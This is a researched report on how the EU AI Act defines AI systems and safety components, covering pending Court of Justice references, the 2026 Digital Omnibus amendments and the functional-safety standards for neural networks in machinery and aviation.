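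The Sofia District Court sent 17 questions to the Court of Justice in November 2024, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). Seven cite the AI Act. In one of these, the court asks whether a judge may demand the source code and the algorithm used for the invoices. The other ten are mostly about consumer-contract terms, such as what Yettel may charge for early termination.

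None of the 17 questions is about whether the billing program meets Article 3(1), and nothing in them indicates that it learned from data. In this request to the EU's highest court, the judge refers to "artificial intelligence [or] automated decisions" as if the Act covered both equally, repeating the everyday confusion between automation and AI.

The same judge referred the dispute again in July 2025, as case C-502/25. In December the Court of Justice found the request manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). A national court has to explain why it needs an answer and how the EU provisions relate to its own law. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still treated the first reference, C-806/24, as open in May 2026, although the second reference in the same dispute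 suggests that the first may have ended by then.

The Sofia court has also sent a case between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins (C-245/25), which EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists as pending. An expert witness used software that was not meant for the EU market, adapted it to European standards and checked its results against professional knowledge. The software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The judge asks whether it is a high-risk AI system, describing it as a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", and the "or" again implies that automation alone is enough to qualify.

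If the program only solves equations of motion, it is unlikely to be AI. The Commission excludes even physics simulations that use machine learning to run faster. But the Court could answer without deciding whether the program is AI, because the high-risk entry for courts covers AI that assists a "judicial authority", and an expert witness isn't one. EU Law Radar, which tracks references to the Court, accepts that literal reading but finds it hard to see why the risk of bias or error should depend on who runs the software. It suggests following the Court's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, which looked at how heavily a decision-maker relied on a score.

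The judge also asks whether a court may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply. Smith thought in May 2026 that neither C-806/24 nor C-245/25 could yet succeed on Article 86. The Court may therefore also dispose of DZI without interpreting Article 3(1).

### System B and the dispute over logistic regression

System B meets all seven elements fairly easily. It runs by itself once somebody supplies the household's details. Its explicit objective is to separate files with a large overpayment from the rest. It produces a prediction, and inspectors act on it. It meets the inference element because statisticians fitted the formula to past cases with known results. The Commission calls this supervised learning and gives fraud detection as an example.

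The difficulty is in paragraph 42, where the Commission excludes systems used "to improve mathematical optimisation", or to speed up and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission adds that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the financial sector and especially banks had requested. Data Protection Report interprets the paragraph similarly. The text gives this reading some support, because the Commission names regression and its remark about many years of use fits regression far better than it fits a new model that speeds up a simulation. If regression is excluded, B is excluded too.

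ICCL instead reads the same sentence to mean that the Commission excludes software that makes an optimisation method run better, and that regression is only an example of a method such software might improve. The heading refers to "improving" optimisation, and the examples that follow, faster weather models and better use of satellite bandwidth, are about computing performance. B estimates which households to inspect and does not improve computing performance.

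ICCL also relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts improving a system's "functioning" with adjusting its "decision making models". This argument is weaker, at least for B, because B's multipliers stay fixed for years and nothing in B adjusts them. ICCL's argument from recital 12 is stronger. Under the recital, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of the three is enough, and a fitted formula that predicts overpayments is plainly a model.

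The mathematics makes ICCL's reading more persuasive. Logistic regression is not itself an optimisation method. It is a model, and statisticians use an optimisation method to fit it. The usual one looks for the coefficients that make this sum as large as possible over all the training files:

*L* = Σ [ *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*) ]

Here *p* is the probability that the formula gives to a file, and *y* is 1 if inspectors found a large overpayment and 0 if they did not. The invented household scored 0.36. If inspectors found a large overpayment, its term in the sum is ln 0.36, or about −1.02. Coefficients that gave it only 0.08 would make the term ln 0.08, or about −2.53, so the first set would fit that file better. If inspectors did not find one, the terms would be −0.45 and −0.08, and the second set would fit better. The computer adjusts the coefficients until it can no longer increase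 the total over all the files.

Engineers commonly train neural networks by maximising the same sum, but compute *p* with many layers instead of one formula. If fitting by optimisation excluded a system from the Act, B and C would both be excluded, along with most of modern machine learning. Linklaters points out that many AI tools are essentially solving optimisation problems. The exclusion only makes sense if it depends on what the system is for, which is how ICCL reads it.

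A lawyer could also argue that B falls under paragraph 49, which excludes systems that a "basic statistical learning rule" can match, because logistic regression could be called such a rule. But every example the Commission gives there is an average or a similarly static estimate, such as the mean time to resolve a support request, while B weighs many facts about each household.

ICCL has the stronger argument, and an agency that runs B should treat it as AI. The outcome is uncertain because the Commission may well have intended what Bertuzzi reported, and national regulators may follow the Commission.

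According to Data Protection Report, lenders commonly use regression to score consumer credit, and insurers use it for life and health underwriting. Both uses are on the Act's high-risk list. If regression is outside the Act's definition of AI, the high-risk duties would not apply to many of these systems, although they would affect people just as much. The duties would then fall mainly on lenders that had moved to newer methods.

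There are reasonable arguments for the exclusion, but they support lighter duties for readable models. They don't show that a regression fitted to data fails to infer, which is the test in Article 3(1). People can read a regression's coefficients, statisticians have understood its weaknesses for decades, and financial supervisors already examine many of the models that banks use. An exclusion would also reward firms for choosing a method they can explain. However, a readable score can still be wrong about people, and loan applicants rarely see the coefficients behind it.

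Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 may also avoid the high-risk duties, under a transitional rule that the guidelines mention. According to Data Protection Report, the duties apply to such a system only after a substantial modification, so a private lender that left its score unchanged could stay outside them indefinitely. Public authorities do not get this indefinite exemption, so the rule is less useful to the owner of B. EU countries have since postponed the high-risk duties, as reported in TRT Haber's *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi*, so the August 2026 date should be checked against the amended Act.

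### System C and exclusion by performance

System C, the network that ranks job applications, is much easier to classify. Its developers trained it on data, the Commission describes deep learning as a kind of machine learning, and the guidelines list a suggested candidate to hire as an example of a recommendation. The Act also lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

The only exclusion that might help C's vendor is paragraph 49, which covers systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission concedes that such a system may technically be machine learning but excludes it "due to its performance".

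Suppose the vendor takes 1,000 old applications for warehouse jobs and 1,000 for engineering jobs. Experienced recruiters have judged every one and found 600 in each set unsuitable. The vendor then counts how often each of three methods agrees with the recruiters. The figures in this table are invented.

| Method | Warehouse jobs | Engineering jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "unsuitable" | 60% | 60% |
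| Logistic regression | 78% | 70% |
| Neural network (system C) | 78% | 84% |

If logistic regression counts as a basic rule, the Act does not cover C when it ranks warehouse workers but does when it ranks engineers. C uses the same kind of network for both, and rejected applicants lose the chance of a job in either case. If the vendor retrained the network and it reached 81% on warehouse jobs, the Act would cover that use too. The vendor could also stay outside the Act by selling a weaker network.

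Equal accuracy can also hide differences between the methods. Each gets 220 of the 1,000 warehouse applications wrong, but not necessarily the same 220. The network might reject far more older applicants than the regression does and still score 78%. An exclusion based on overall accuracy would remove the duty to check for that difference.

Somebody also has to build the simpler model for the comparison. Under self-classification, the vendor would build it and choose the test data and the performance measure, and the vendor gains if the simpler model does well.

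On a narrower reading, a basic rule means something like an average, in line with the Commission's examples. C then falls outside the Act only if it is no more accurate than always answering "unsuitable", which would be right 60% of the time here. This is the more sensible reading, but it has the odd result that a hiring tool that had learned nothing useful would be exempt from the duties meant to catch bad hiring tools.

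Data Protection Report notes that the guidelines draw no clear line between "basic" and "advanced" methods. The larger problem is that Article 3(1) does not mention performance. The Commission concludes that classification should depend on a system's architecture and functionality, and a rival model's performance is part of neither. A vendor who relied on paragraph 49 to argue that a neural network is not AI would be taking a serious risk.

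### System D, and whether the definition matters much

System D, the agent that switches phone contracts, is plainly an AI system. The Commission gives language models that learn to predict the next word or part of a word as an example of self-supervised learning. D is far more independent than the definition requires, and it generates both content and decisions. Yet switching phone contracts isn't on the high-risk list. The main duty of D's provider is probably to make sure people who deal with D directly, such as staff at the old phone company, know they are dealing with AI.

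Examples like D support the argument that concern over the definition is exaggerated. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Linklaters calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep" and argues that the heavily regulated uses will often need technology that is clearly AI, and that for other uses, whether a system counts as AI makes little practical difference.

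This holds for D and C, but not for B, or for credit scoring and insurance, where simple formulas are common and the duties are heavy. The definition is least clear for some of the uses where it matters most. The Act's prohibitions have the same problem. If regression were not AI, for example, the ban on social scoring would not cover a scoring scheme that ran on it.

### How practitioners cope

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched 11 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff classify their own projects with an online questionnaire. The projects included a chatbot for cybersecurity questions and a system that looks for fights in train CCTV. The employees often struggled to say whether a project met the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Of the ten who answered a follow-up survey, half said they felt confident using the questionnaire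 without help.

Another 67 employees then used an improved version on their own, and 21 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine of them mentioned the question about other EU product laws. These results may understate how hard the definition of AI is to apply, because the questionnaire asked people about "your AI system", so they probably brought projects that they already thought of as AI. The owner of a regression formula or a rule engine would have had less reason to take part. The study also measured how people coped with the questions, not whether they reached the right answer.

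The tool shows how easily a paraphrase can change which systems count as AI. Its questions, which two legal experts had checked, were whether the system generates outputs from input data, makes decisions with some autonomy, and "infers responses rather than following only fixed rules". The owner of a medical expert system would probably answer no to the last, although paragraph 39 treats such systems as AI. The owner of B could answer no to the second by arguing that a risk score isn't a decision, although Article 3(1) also includes predictions.

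Schnitzer and colleagues collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines. They think the guidelines help, for example by confirming that machine learning counts as AI, but point out that the Commission excludes systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns without defining how limited that capacity has to be.

Data Protection Report recommends checking the use before the technology. Organisations can set aside ordinary tools with no AI features and no part in automated decisions, such as a word processor. If a use might be prohibited, an organisation should check whether the ban covers the practice itself, because the fines are high and other laws probably restrict it anyway. The Commission's exclusions are worth working through only for high-risk uses and those with transparency duties. An organisation that relies on an exclusion should record the paragraph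 and the version of the guidelines it used, since the Commission can rewrite the guidelines and the Court of Justice doesn't have to follow them.

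## Deciding whether software is a safety component under EU law

The EU AI Act's heavy duties, such as risk management, checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems, so meeting the definition of AI in Article 3(1) is not enough to trigger them. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which is how systems B and C qualify. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Whether that AI is high-risk usually depends on whether the software is a "safety component".

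The EU changed the definition of "safety component" before any company had to comply with the high-risk duties that depend on it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change when it took effect on 27 July 2026. It also postponed those duties and moved machinery to a separate set of rules.

### The two tests in Article 6(1)

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) divide Article 6(1) into two tests, and software has to pass both.

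Under the component test, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by a law in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, not products, so a company that sells an AI add-on for boilers has to start with the law on gas appliances. Software supplied later, as an update or a remote service, can also be a component.

The assessment test is met only if the product-safety law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation called a notified body checks the product's design, its production or both.

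Several product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A manufacturer that follows them does not need a notified body, but the Commission still treats the law as requiring third-party assessment. Otherwise, manufacturers could choose their own risk class by choosing a procedure. Article 43(3) supports the Commission's reading. It lets manufacturers of high-risk products keep the self-assessment option if they also follow standards that cover the AI requirements. This rule would rarely apply if having the option took a product out of the high-risk class.

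Under Article 6(1c), which the Omnibus added, a product does not meet the assessment test if it needs third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. A wireless speaker with AI in it therefore does not become high-risk because of its radio.

### The definition before and after July 2026

Under Article 3(14), software is a safety component if it fulfils a "safety function" or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The 2024 text left "safety function" undefined.

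| Point | 2024 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | No definition | The component's "intended purpose" must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property (Article 3(14)) |
| Assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience and quality control | No mention | Systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of these are not safety components (Article 6(1a)) |
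| Dangerous failure | Enough by itself | Still enough if the failure "would endanger health and safety", even for a system on the excluded list (Article 6(1b)) |

Lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 7. They thought the old definition was too unclear for providers (the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names) and could extend the high-risk class further than the risks justify.

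The amendment may have written an existing interpretation into law. The Commission's draft guidelines interpret the 2024 text, yet they contain the same purpose test as the amendment and nearly the same list of excluded functions. But the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, twelve days after Parliament and the Council reached their provisional deal, so its officials may have borrowed from the deal.

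Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and says it mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and wanted deeper cuts. The criticism is largely fair when applied to the definition, because Article 6(1b) brings back any system on the excluded list whose failure would hurt people.

The purpose ground gives providers a good deal of control, because the company that would bear the duties writes most of the evidence about purpose. Article 3(12) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

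The provider has less control over the failure ground, where the Commission looks at how the system is built and how it can go wrong. The Commission counts wrong outputs, delays, loss of function and gradual decline in performance as failures. A theoretical danger is not enough, and neither is financial loss or inconvenience.

The list of exclusions also includes "automation", a word that ordinarily covers emergency stops as well as automatic doors. The phrase "non-safety related aspects" keeps emergency stops in scope, but a vendor could quote the list without that phrase and describe a protective system as mere automation.

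### A controller that saves energy

A factory controller that has learned from past data how to reduce electricity use has no safety function under the amended text, because saving energy is performance optimisation. The same was probably true under the 2024 text. Whether the controller is a safety component therefore depends on what happens when it fails.

| What the controller adjusts | What a failure could do | 2024 text | Amended text |
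|---|---|---|---|
| Starting times of machines | Raise the electricity bill | Not a safety component | Not a safety component |
| Fans that clear solvent vapour | Let the vapour build up and explode | Safety component | Safety component |
| Cooling of an unattended compressor | Burn out the compressor, with nobody at risk | Safety component | Doubtful |

The first two rows follow two examples in the draft guidelines. Software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire, but software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not.

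The compressor shows a possible gap in the amended text. Article 3(14) still protects property, but Article 6(1b), which brings optimisers back into scope, mentions only "health and safety". The manufacturer could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes this controller and that Article 6(1b) does not bring it back. A regulator could reply that cooling a machine to stop it burning out is not a "non-safety related" function. The regulator has the better argument, because recital 7 still refers to persons or property and gives no sign that lawmakers meant to drop property damage.

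Even the controller that could cause an explosion counts as high-risk only if the fans fall under a law in Annex I, such as the one on equipment for explosive atmospheres, and are of a type that needs third-party assessment. If the same software managed the ventilation of the whole building, it might not be a component of any regulated product, although the workers would be in the same danger.

### A camera that stops a press

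Suppose a metal press has a camera and a neural network that recognises hands, and this system stops the press when a hand enters. The system's purpose is to prevent injury, so it is a safety component under both versions. The Commission gives almost the same example, a vision system that stops a robot when someone enters its work area.

A light curtain does the same job by stopping the press whenever something interrupts a beam. It follows a fixed rule, so it is probably not AI under Article 3(1), in which case the Act would not cover it.

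The Omnibus changed the consequences of the camera's classification but not the classification itself. In Annex I of the AI Act, it moved the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, from Section A to Section B, which also contains the laws on cars and aircraft. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to Section A products, but only a few of its articles apply to Section B products, and the remaining requirements have to come from each sector's own law. If the press is of a type that needs third-party assessment, its camera is still high-risk under Article 6(1), but the Commission has yet to write most of the resulting duties.

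### A convenience that workers treat as a safeguard

Suppose the manufacturer also sells a feature called "auto-pause", which uses a camera to pause the press and save power when the operator leaves the control position. Operators learn that the press stops when they walk away, so they no longer switch it off before reaching in from the side to clear scrap. One day the camera misidentifies a coat on a chair as the operator, and the press keeps running.

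The manufacturer can argue that auto-pause has no safety function because its purpose is to save power. That defence would fail if a sales brochure showed a worker clearing scrap from a paused press, because sales materials count as evidence of purpose.

Without such a brochure, the answer depends on the failure ground, which can be read either way. The manufacturer could argue that a press without auto-pause is just as dangerous, so a failure only returns the machine to its normal state. A safety representative could answer that nobody reached into the running press before auto-pause existed. The draft guidelines define endangerment as an increase in hazard, but they do not specify whether the baseline is an ordinary press or the way people now work.

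Article 3(13) of the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14) does not use the term. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse when they manage risks. This duty does not help decide whether a system is high-risk. The draft guidelines do support the safety representative. In a footnote on smart locks, thermostats and child locks, the Commission says that whether software is a safety component can depend on "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use".

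Article 6(1a) gives the manufacturer limited help because it excludes systems "solely used" for convenience and similar functions, and these operators use auto-pause as protection. Recital 7 refers to what a system is "intended" to do, so the manufacturer could argue that how operators use the feature is irrelevant. But once the manufacturer learns from accident reports or site visits that people rely on it for protection, it would be unwise to keep classifying it as a convenience.

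### When the duties start

No provider has to meet the high-risk duties yet. The Omnibus changed the starting dates in Article 113 as follows.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including systems B and C | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amended definition in Article 3(14) is already in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for the new paragraphs of Article 6, which is right for products. But Annex III also uses the term "safety component" for critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, and Article 113 seems to apply the new exclusions to those systems from 2 December 2027.

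The transitional rule, which exempts older systems until their design changes significantly, now uses the new dates. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Recital 39 extends the transitional rule to whole product lines. If a company sells one unit of an AI door controller for lifts in July 2028, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch products shortly before the deadline, and the rules may have little visible effect for some time after 2028.

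Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by the lack of standards, which are indeed late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. If the remaining standards are not ready by August 2028, and the Commission has not adopted substitutes, manufacturers will not be able to use the self-assessment option in Article 43(3) for products with high-risk AI.

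### Why lawmakers moved machinery, and what critics expect

In recital 42, lawmakers say that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps", and that the machinery sector needs simpler rules. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that parts of the machinery industry lobbied for lighter compliance on grounds of competitiveness. Ståhl and Romani write for the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposed the move, so they are describing the industry's case as opponents.

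The Commission's original proposal would have amended only the AI Act and the EU's aviation-safety law, judging by its title in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The machinery change came during negotiations. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal that observers had expected in late April. Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

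Ståhl and Romani object that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. Recital 37 of the Omnibus confirms this by listing three articles that let manufacturers add AI checks to their existing risk and quality systems. Manufacturers could reply that combining two sets of requirements is still more work than following one. Lawmakers gave no estimate of that extra work in the recitals, so it is hard to judge how much the move will save.

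The unions also object that machinery has no AI-specific safeguards until replacement rules arrive, which could be as late as August 2028. The move did not cause that delay, because the AI Act's own duties for products would not start before 2 August 2028 either. The Omnibus requires the Commission to ensure that the machinery requirements apply by that date. Because this deadline binds only the Commission, lift manufacturers will have AI duties while press manufacturers have none if the Commission is late.

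Ståhl and Romani worry that narrowing the definition of a safety component further could exclude emergency braking. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Emergency braking is clearly a safety function under the amended definition, so excluding it would take another amendment.

The text already contains a more definite loss, because Article 26 of the AI Act no longer applies to AI in machinery. That article covers organisations that use high-risk AI and requires employers to assign trained people to oversee the system and to tell workers about it before using it. The new machinery requirements must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as data, testing, human oversight, logs, quality management and incident reporting, but they need not reflect Article 26. General workplace-safety law still binds the factory owner, but workers beside the press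 lose these specific protections unless another law supplies them.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the aim is to reorganise duties without eliminating them, and the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Other sectors may see changes too, because under the new Article 2(13) the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the AI Act's duties.

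The move also leaves press manufacturers with two meanings of "safety component". The Machinery Regulation's own definition covers only parts that a company designs or intends for a safety function and sells separately. The Commission says this definition does not apply when classifying AI under Article 6(1). An energy controller whose failure could injure someone may therefore be a safety component for the new AI requirements but not for the rest of the Machinery Regulation. If a vendor says its software "is not a safety component", the buyer should ask which definition the vendor used and whether the vendor considered dangerous failures as well as the product's stated purpose.

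## Checking that safety evidence fits the kind of system

Classing the press camera as a safety component helps decide whether EU law requires evidence from its maker, but an engineer still has to work out what kind of evidence is suitable. The evidence that suits a light curtain doesn't suit a neural network that recognises hands.

### Software with a complete specification

Pressure vessels often rely on a fixed rule. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes an arrangement in which sensors measure the pressure, a controller applies an if-then rule, and a valve shuts off the supply. For example, the rule might be to close the valve if either of two sensors reads more than 10 bar. A sensor with a 12-bit output can give 4,096 different readings, so two sensors give about 16.8 million combinations. A test rig that tries 1,000 combinations a second can check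 every result against the written requirement in under five hours. The engineer still has to check the wiring, the timing and whether 10 bar was the right limit, but doesn't need to estimate what the rule will do.

Larger programs have too many combinations to test them all, so engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test that would fail if the code were wrong. This works because somebody wrote down in advance what the program should do.

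Nobody can write a specification for the camera that states, in terms of pixels, which images contain a hand. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, the number of possible greyscale images has more than 24,000 digits. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical copy of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the missing specification first among the problems of verifying AI. Developers use labelled photographs instead of a specification and estimate from a sample how often the network is wrong.

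The word "deterministic" causes confusion in safety arguments. According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), these arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe across all its functions. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European aviation standards committee, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Yet a network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. The uncertainty is about how it will respond to images that nobody has tried. A vendor who says that its model is deterministic has therefore addressed only the first part of the traditional argument, and still has the harder task of showing that the model's behaviour is safe.

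A learned function can also get worse while its weights stay the same. If developers trained the camera's network on bare hands and the factory then issues blue gloves, the network may miss more hands. The pressure rule doesn't have this weakness, although its sensors can drift.

Some learned models are small enough to check completely. An auditor could calculate system B's fraud score for every combination of household facts and confirm that the program follows its published formula. Checking whether the formula picks out the right households would still require inspection results.

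### How IEC 61508 grades safety functions

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment working correctly. Sector standards such as ISO 26262, for road vehicles, adapt it. Engineers first assess the hazards, then assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 based on how reliable it has to be.

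| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | Less than 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million | Less than 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

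Physical parts break at random, and makers can measure how often. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the input that triggers it arrives. For software, IEC 61508 therefore recommends design, review and testing methods that become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises, rather than asking developers to measure an hourly failure rate.

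The second edition's tables of methods do mention AI in one entry, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which the committee marked as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. The entry is narrower than a ban on machine learning, though people sometimes treat it as one. It concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, and a developer can justify using a method that the committee advises against. The accompanying description refers to rules that developers can derive from the specification and check against it, which fits an expert system much better than a neural network. That was a natural reading of "AI" in the 1990s, when the committee wrote the first edition. The second edition, from 2010, is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third.

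### Why "99% accurate" is not a failure rate

Suppose a safety function has run for *n* hours without a dangerous failure. If failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, so *n* has to be about 30 million hours. Running day and night, a single press would need about 3,400 years to accumulate them, and a thousand presses would need almost three and a half years. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. Retraining the network arguably restarts the count, because the earlier hours belong to a different model. SIL 1 requires only 300,000 hours, which 100 presses could accumulate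 in about four months.

A vendor is more likely to report that its camera is "99% accurate on a test set". This figure measures errors per picture, while the SIL limit is set in dangerous failures per hour. To convert one to the other, an engineer needs to know how often hands enter the press.

If hands enter ten times an hour and the camera misses 1% of them, it misses one every ten hours, which is a million times the SIL 3 limit. To meet the limit at that pace, it could miss no more than one hand in 100 million. The 3/*n* rule also applies to separate trials, so showing this by testing would take about 300 million hands without a miss. Even a perfect score on 10,000 pictures of hands would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 0.03%, or about one miss every two weeks of continuous running.

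That calculation generously assumes that the camera catches 99% of hands. But accuracy is usually measured over all the pictures, so if 99 in every 100 test pictures show an empty press, a camera that never recognises a hand is 99% accurate.

If a glove causes the network to miss a hand in one picture, the network will probably miss it in the next too. Two pictures would cut a 1% miss rate to 1 in 10,000 only if the errors were independent. The camera takes many pictures a second, so the vendor might argue that a later one will probably catch a missed hand, but it would need to measure how often the network misses the same hand in successive pictures.

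The exchange fails in the other direction too. If presses ran for 30 million hours without a failure, but their fences were so good that hands got in only three times, a camera that misses 1% of hands would have a 97% chance of a perfect record. Those hours show that the presses were safe, and perhaps that the fences were good, but almost nothing about the camera.

The 1% miss rate is closest to the table's measure of the chance of failing when needed, and by that measure it would fall within SIL 1. A vendor could quote that level only if the test pictures fairly represented the occasions when hands entered the press, and if those occasions came no more than once a year, which is unlikely for a press that someone would buy a camera for.

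### What newer standards ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides AI techniques into three classes according to how far people can check them. Developers can check Class I techniques with existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but other known methods can make up the difference. For Class III, nobody has yet identified adequate methods.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a consultation page from the UK's national standards body, the draft covers Class I software directly and Class II software in combination with a further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't extend this to Class III. For a safety engineer, the classes are a better trigger than the word "AI" because they separate systems by the evidence available for them.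 Somebody still has to choose the class, and a vendor has a reason to prefer Class I. A technique may also move to a lower class as methods improve, so a certificate should name the edition used.

TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469, which sets no requirements. According to BSI, the new series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 worked examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on 11 April 2026, so a vendor who claims to comply with "TS 22440" should say which part and which draft.

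The second situation, a conventional guard around a learned function, avoids much of the statistical problem. Myklebust and colleagues show a design, adapted from TR 5469, in which a supervisor monitors the network's output and can restrict it or switch to a simple backup. For instance, a press could keep its light curtain and use the camera only to control when it slows down. Engineers can then base the safety claim on the curtain and need to show much less about the network.

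*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for cars, where integrity levels run from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. It pairs a learned function that has to meet ASIL D with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B. ISO 26262 lets developers split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts, but if one part meets only ASIL B, the other must meet ASIL B too. The learned function would still need substantial evidence of its own unless the monitor met ASIL D alone, so the arrangement may save less work than it appears to.

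In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. *Taming Silent Failures* says it focuses on the unpredictable behaviour of learned components when given inputs unlike their training data. ISO/PAS 8800 accompanies ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot see through fog. Many dangerous errors by neural networks are of this kind. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) draws on both documents.

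### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation standards rely heavily on tracing each line of code to a requirement, so learned software posed a particular problem for regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on samples can "generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data". Developers therefore have to justify their choice of data as well as their code.

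Developers first define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the learned part must work. For a camera that recognises runways, this might cover light, weather, distance and angle of approach. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this definition then guides data collection. If the domain includes dusk and the training set has no pictures taken at dusk, an assessor can find the gap before anyone measures accuracy.

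In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they selected and labelled their data, whether it is representative, and how they will detect a decline in performance after approval. The agency proposes to begin with less critical functions and wants to rule out "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems", as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The reason, according to TR 5469, is that a function that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

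Most of these documents are unfinished.

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | Safety functions in general | In force; third edition expected in early 2027 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Published in 2024; information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | Part 3 at committee-draft stage in April |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
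| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal of November 2025 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Guidance, extended to symbolic AI and reinforcement learning | Proposal; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

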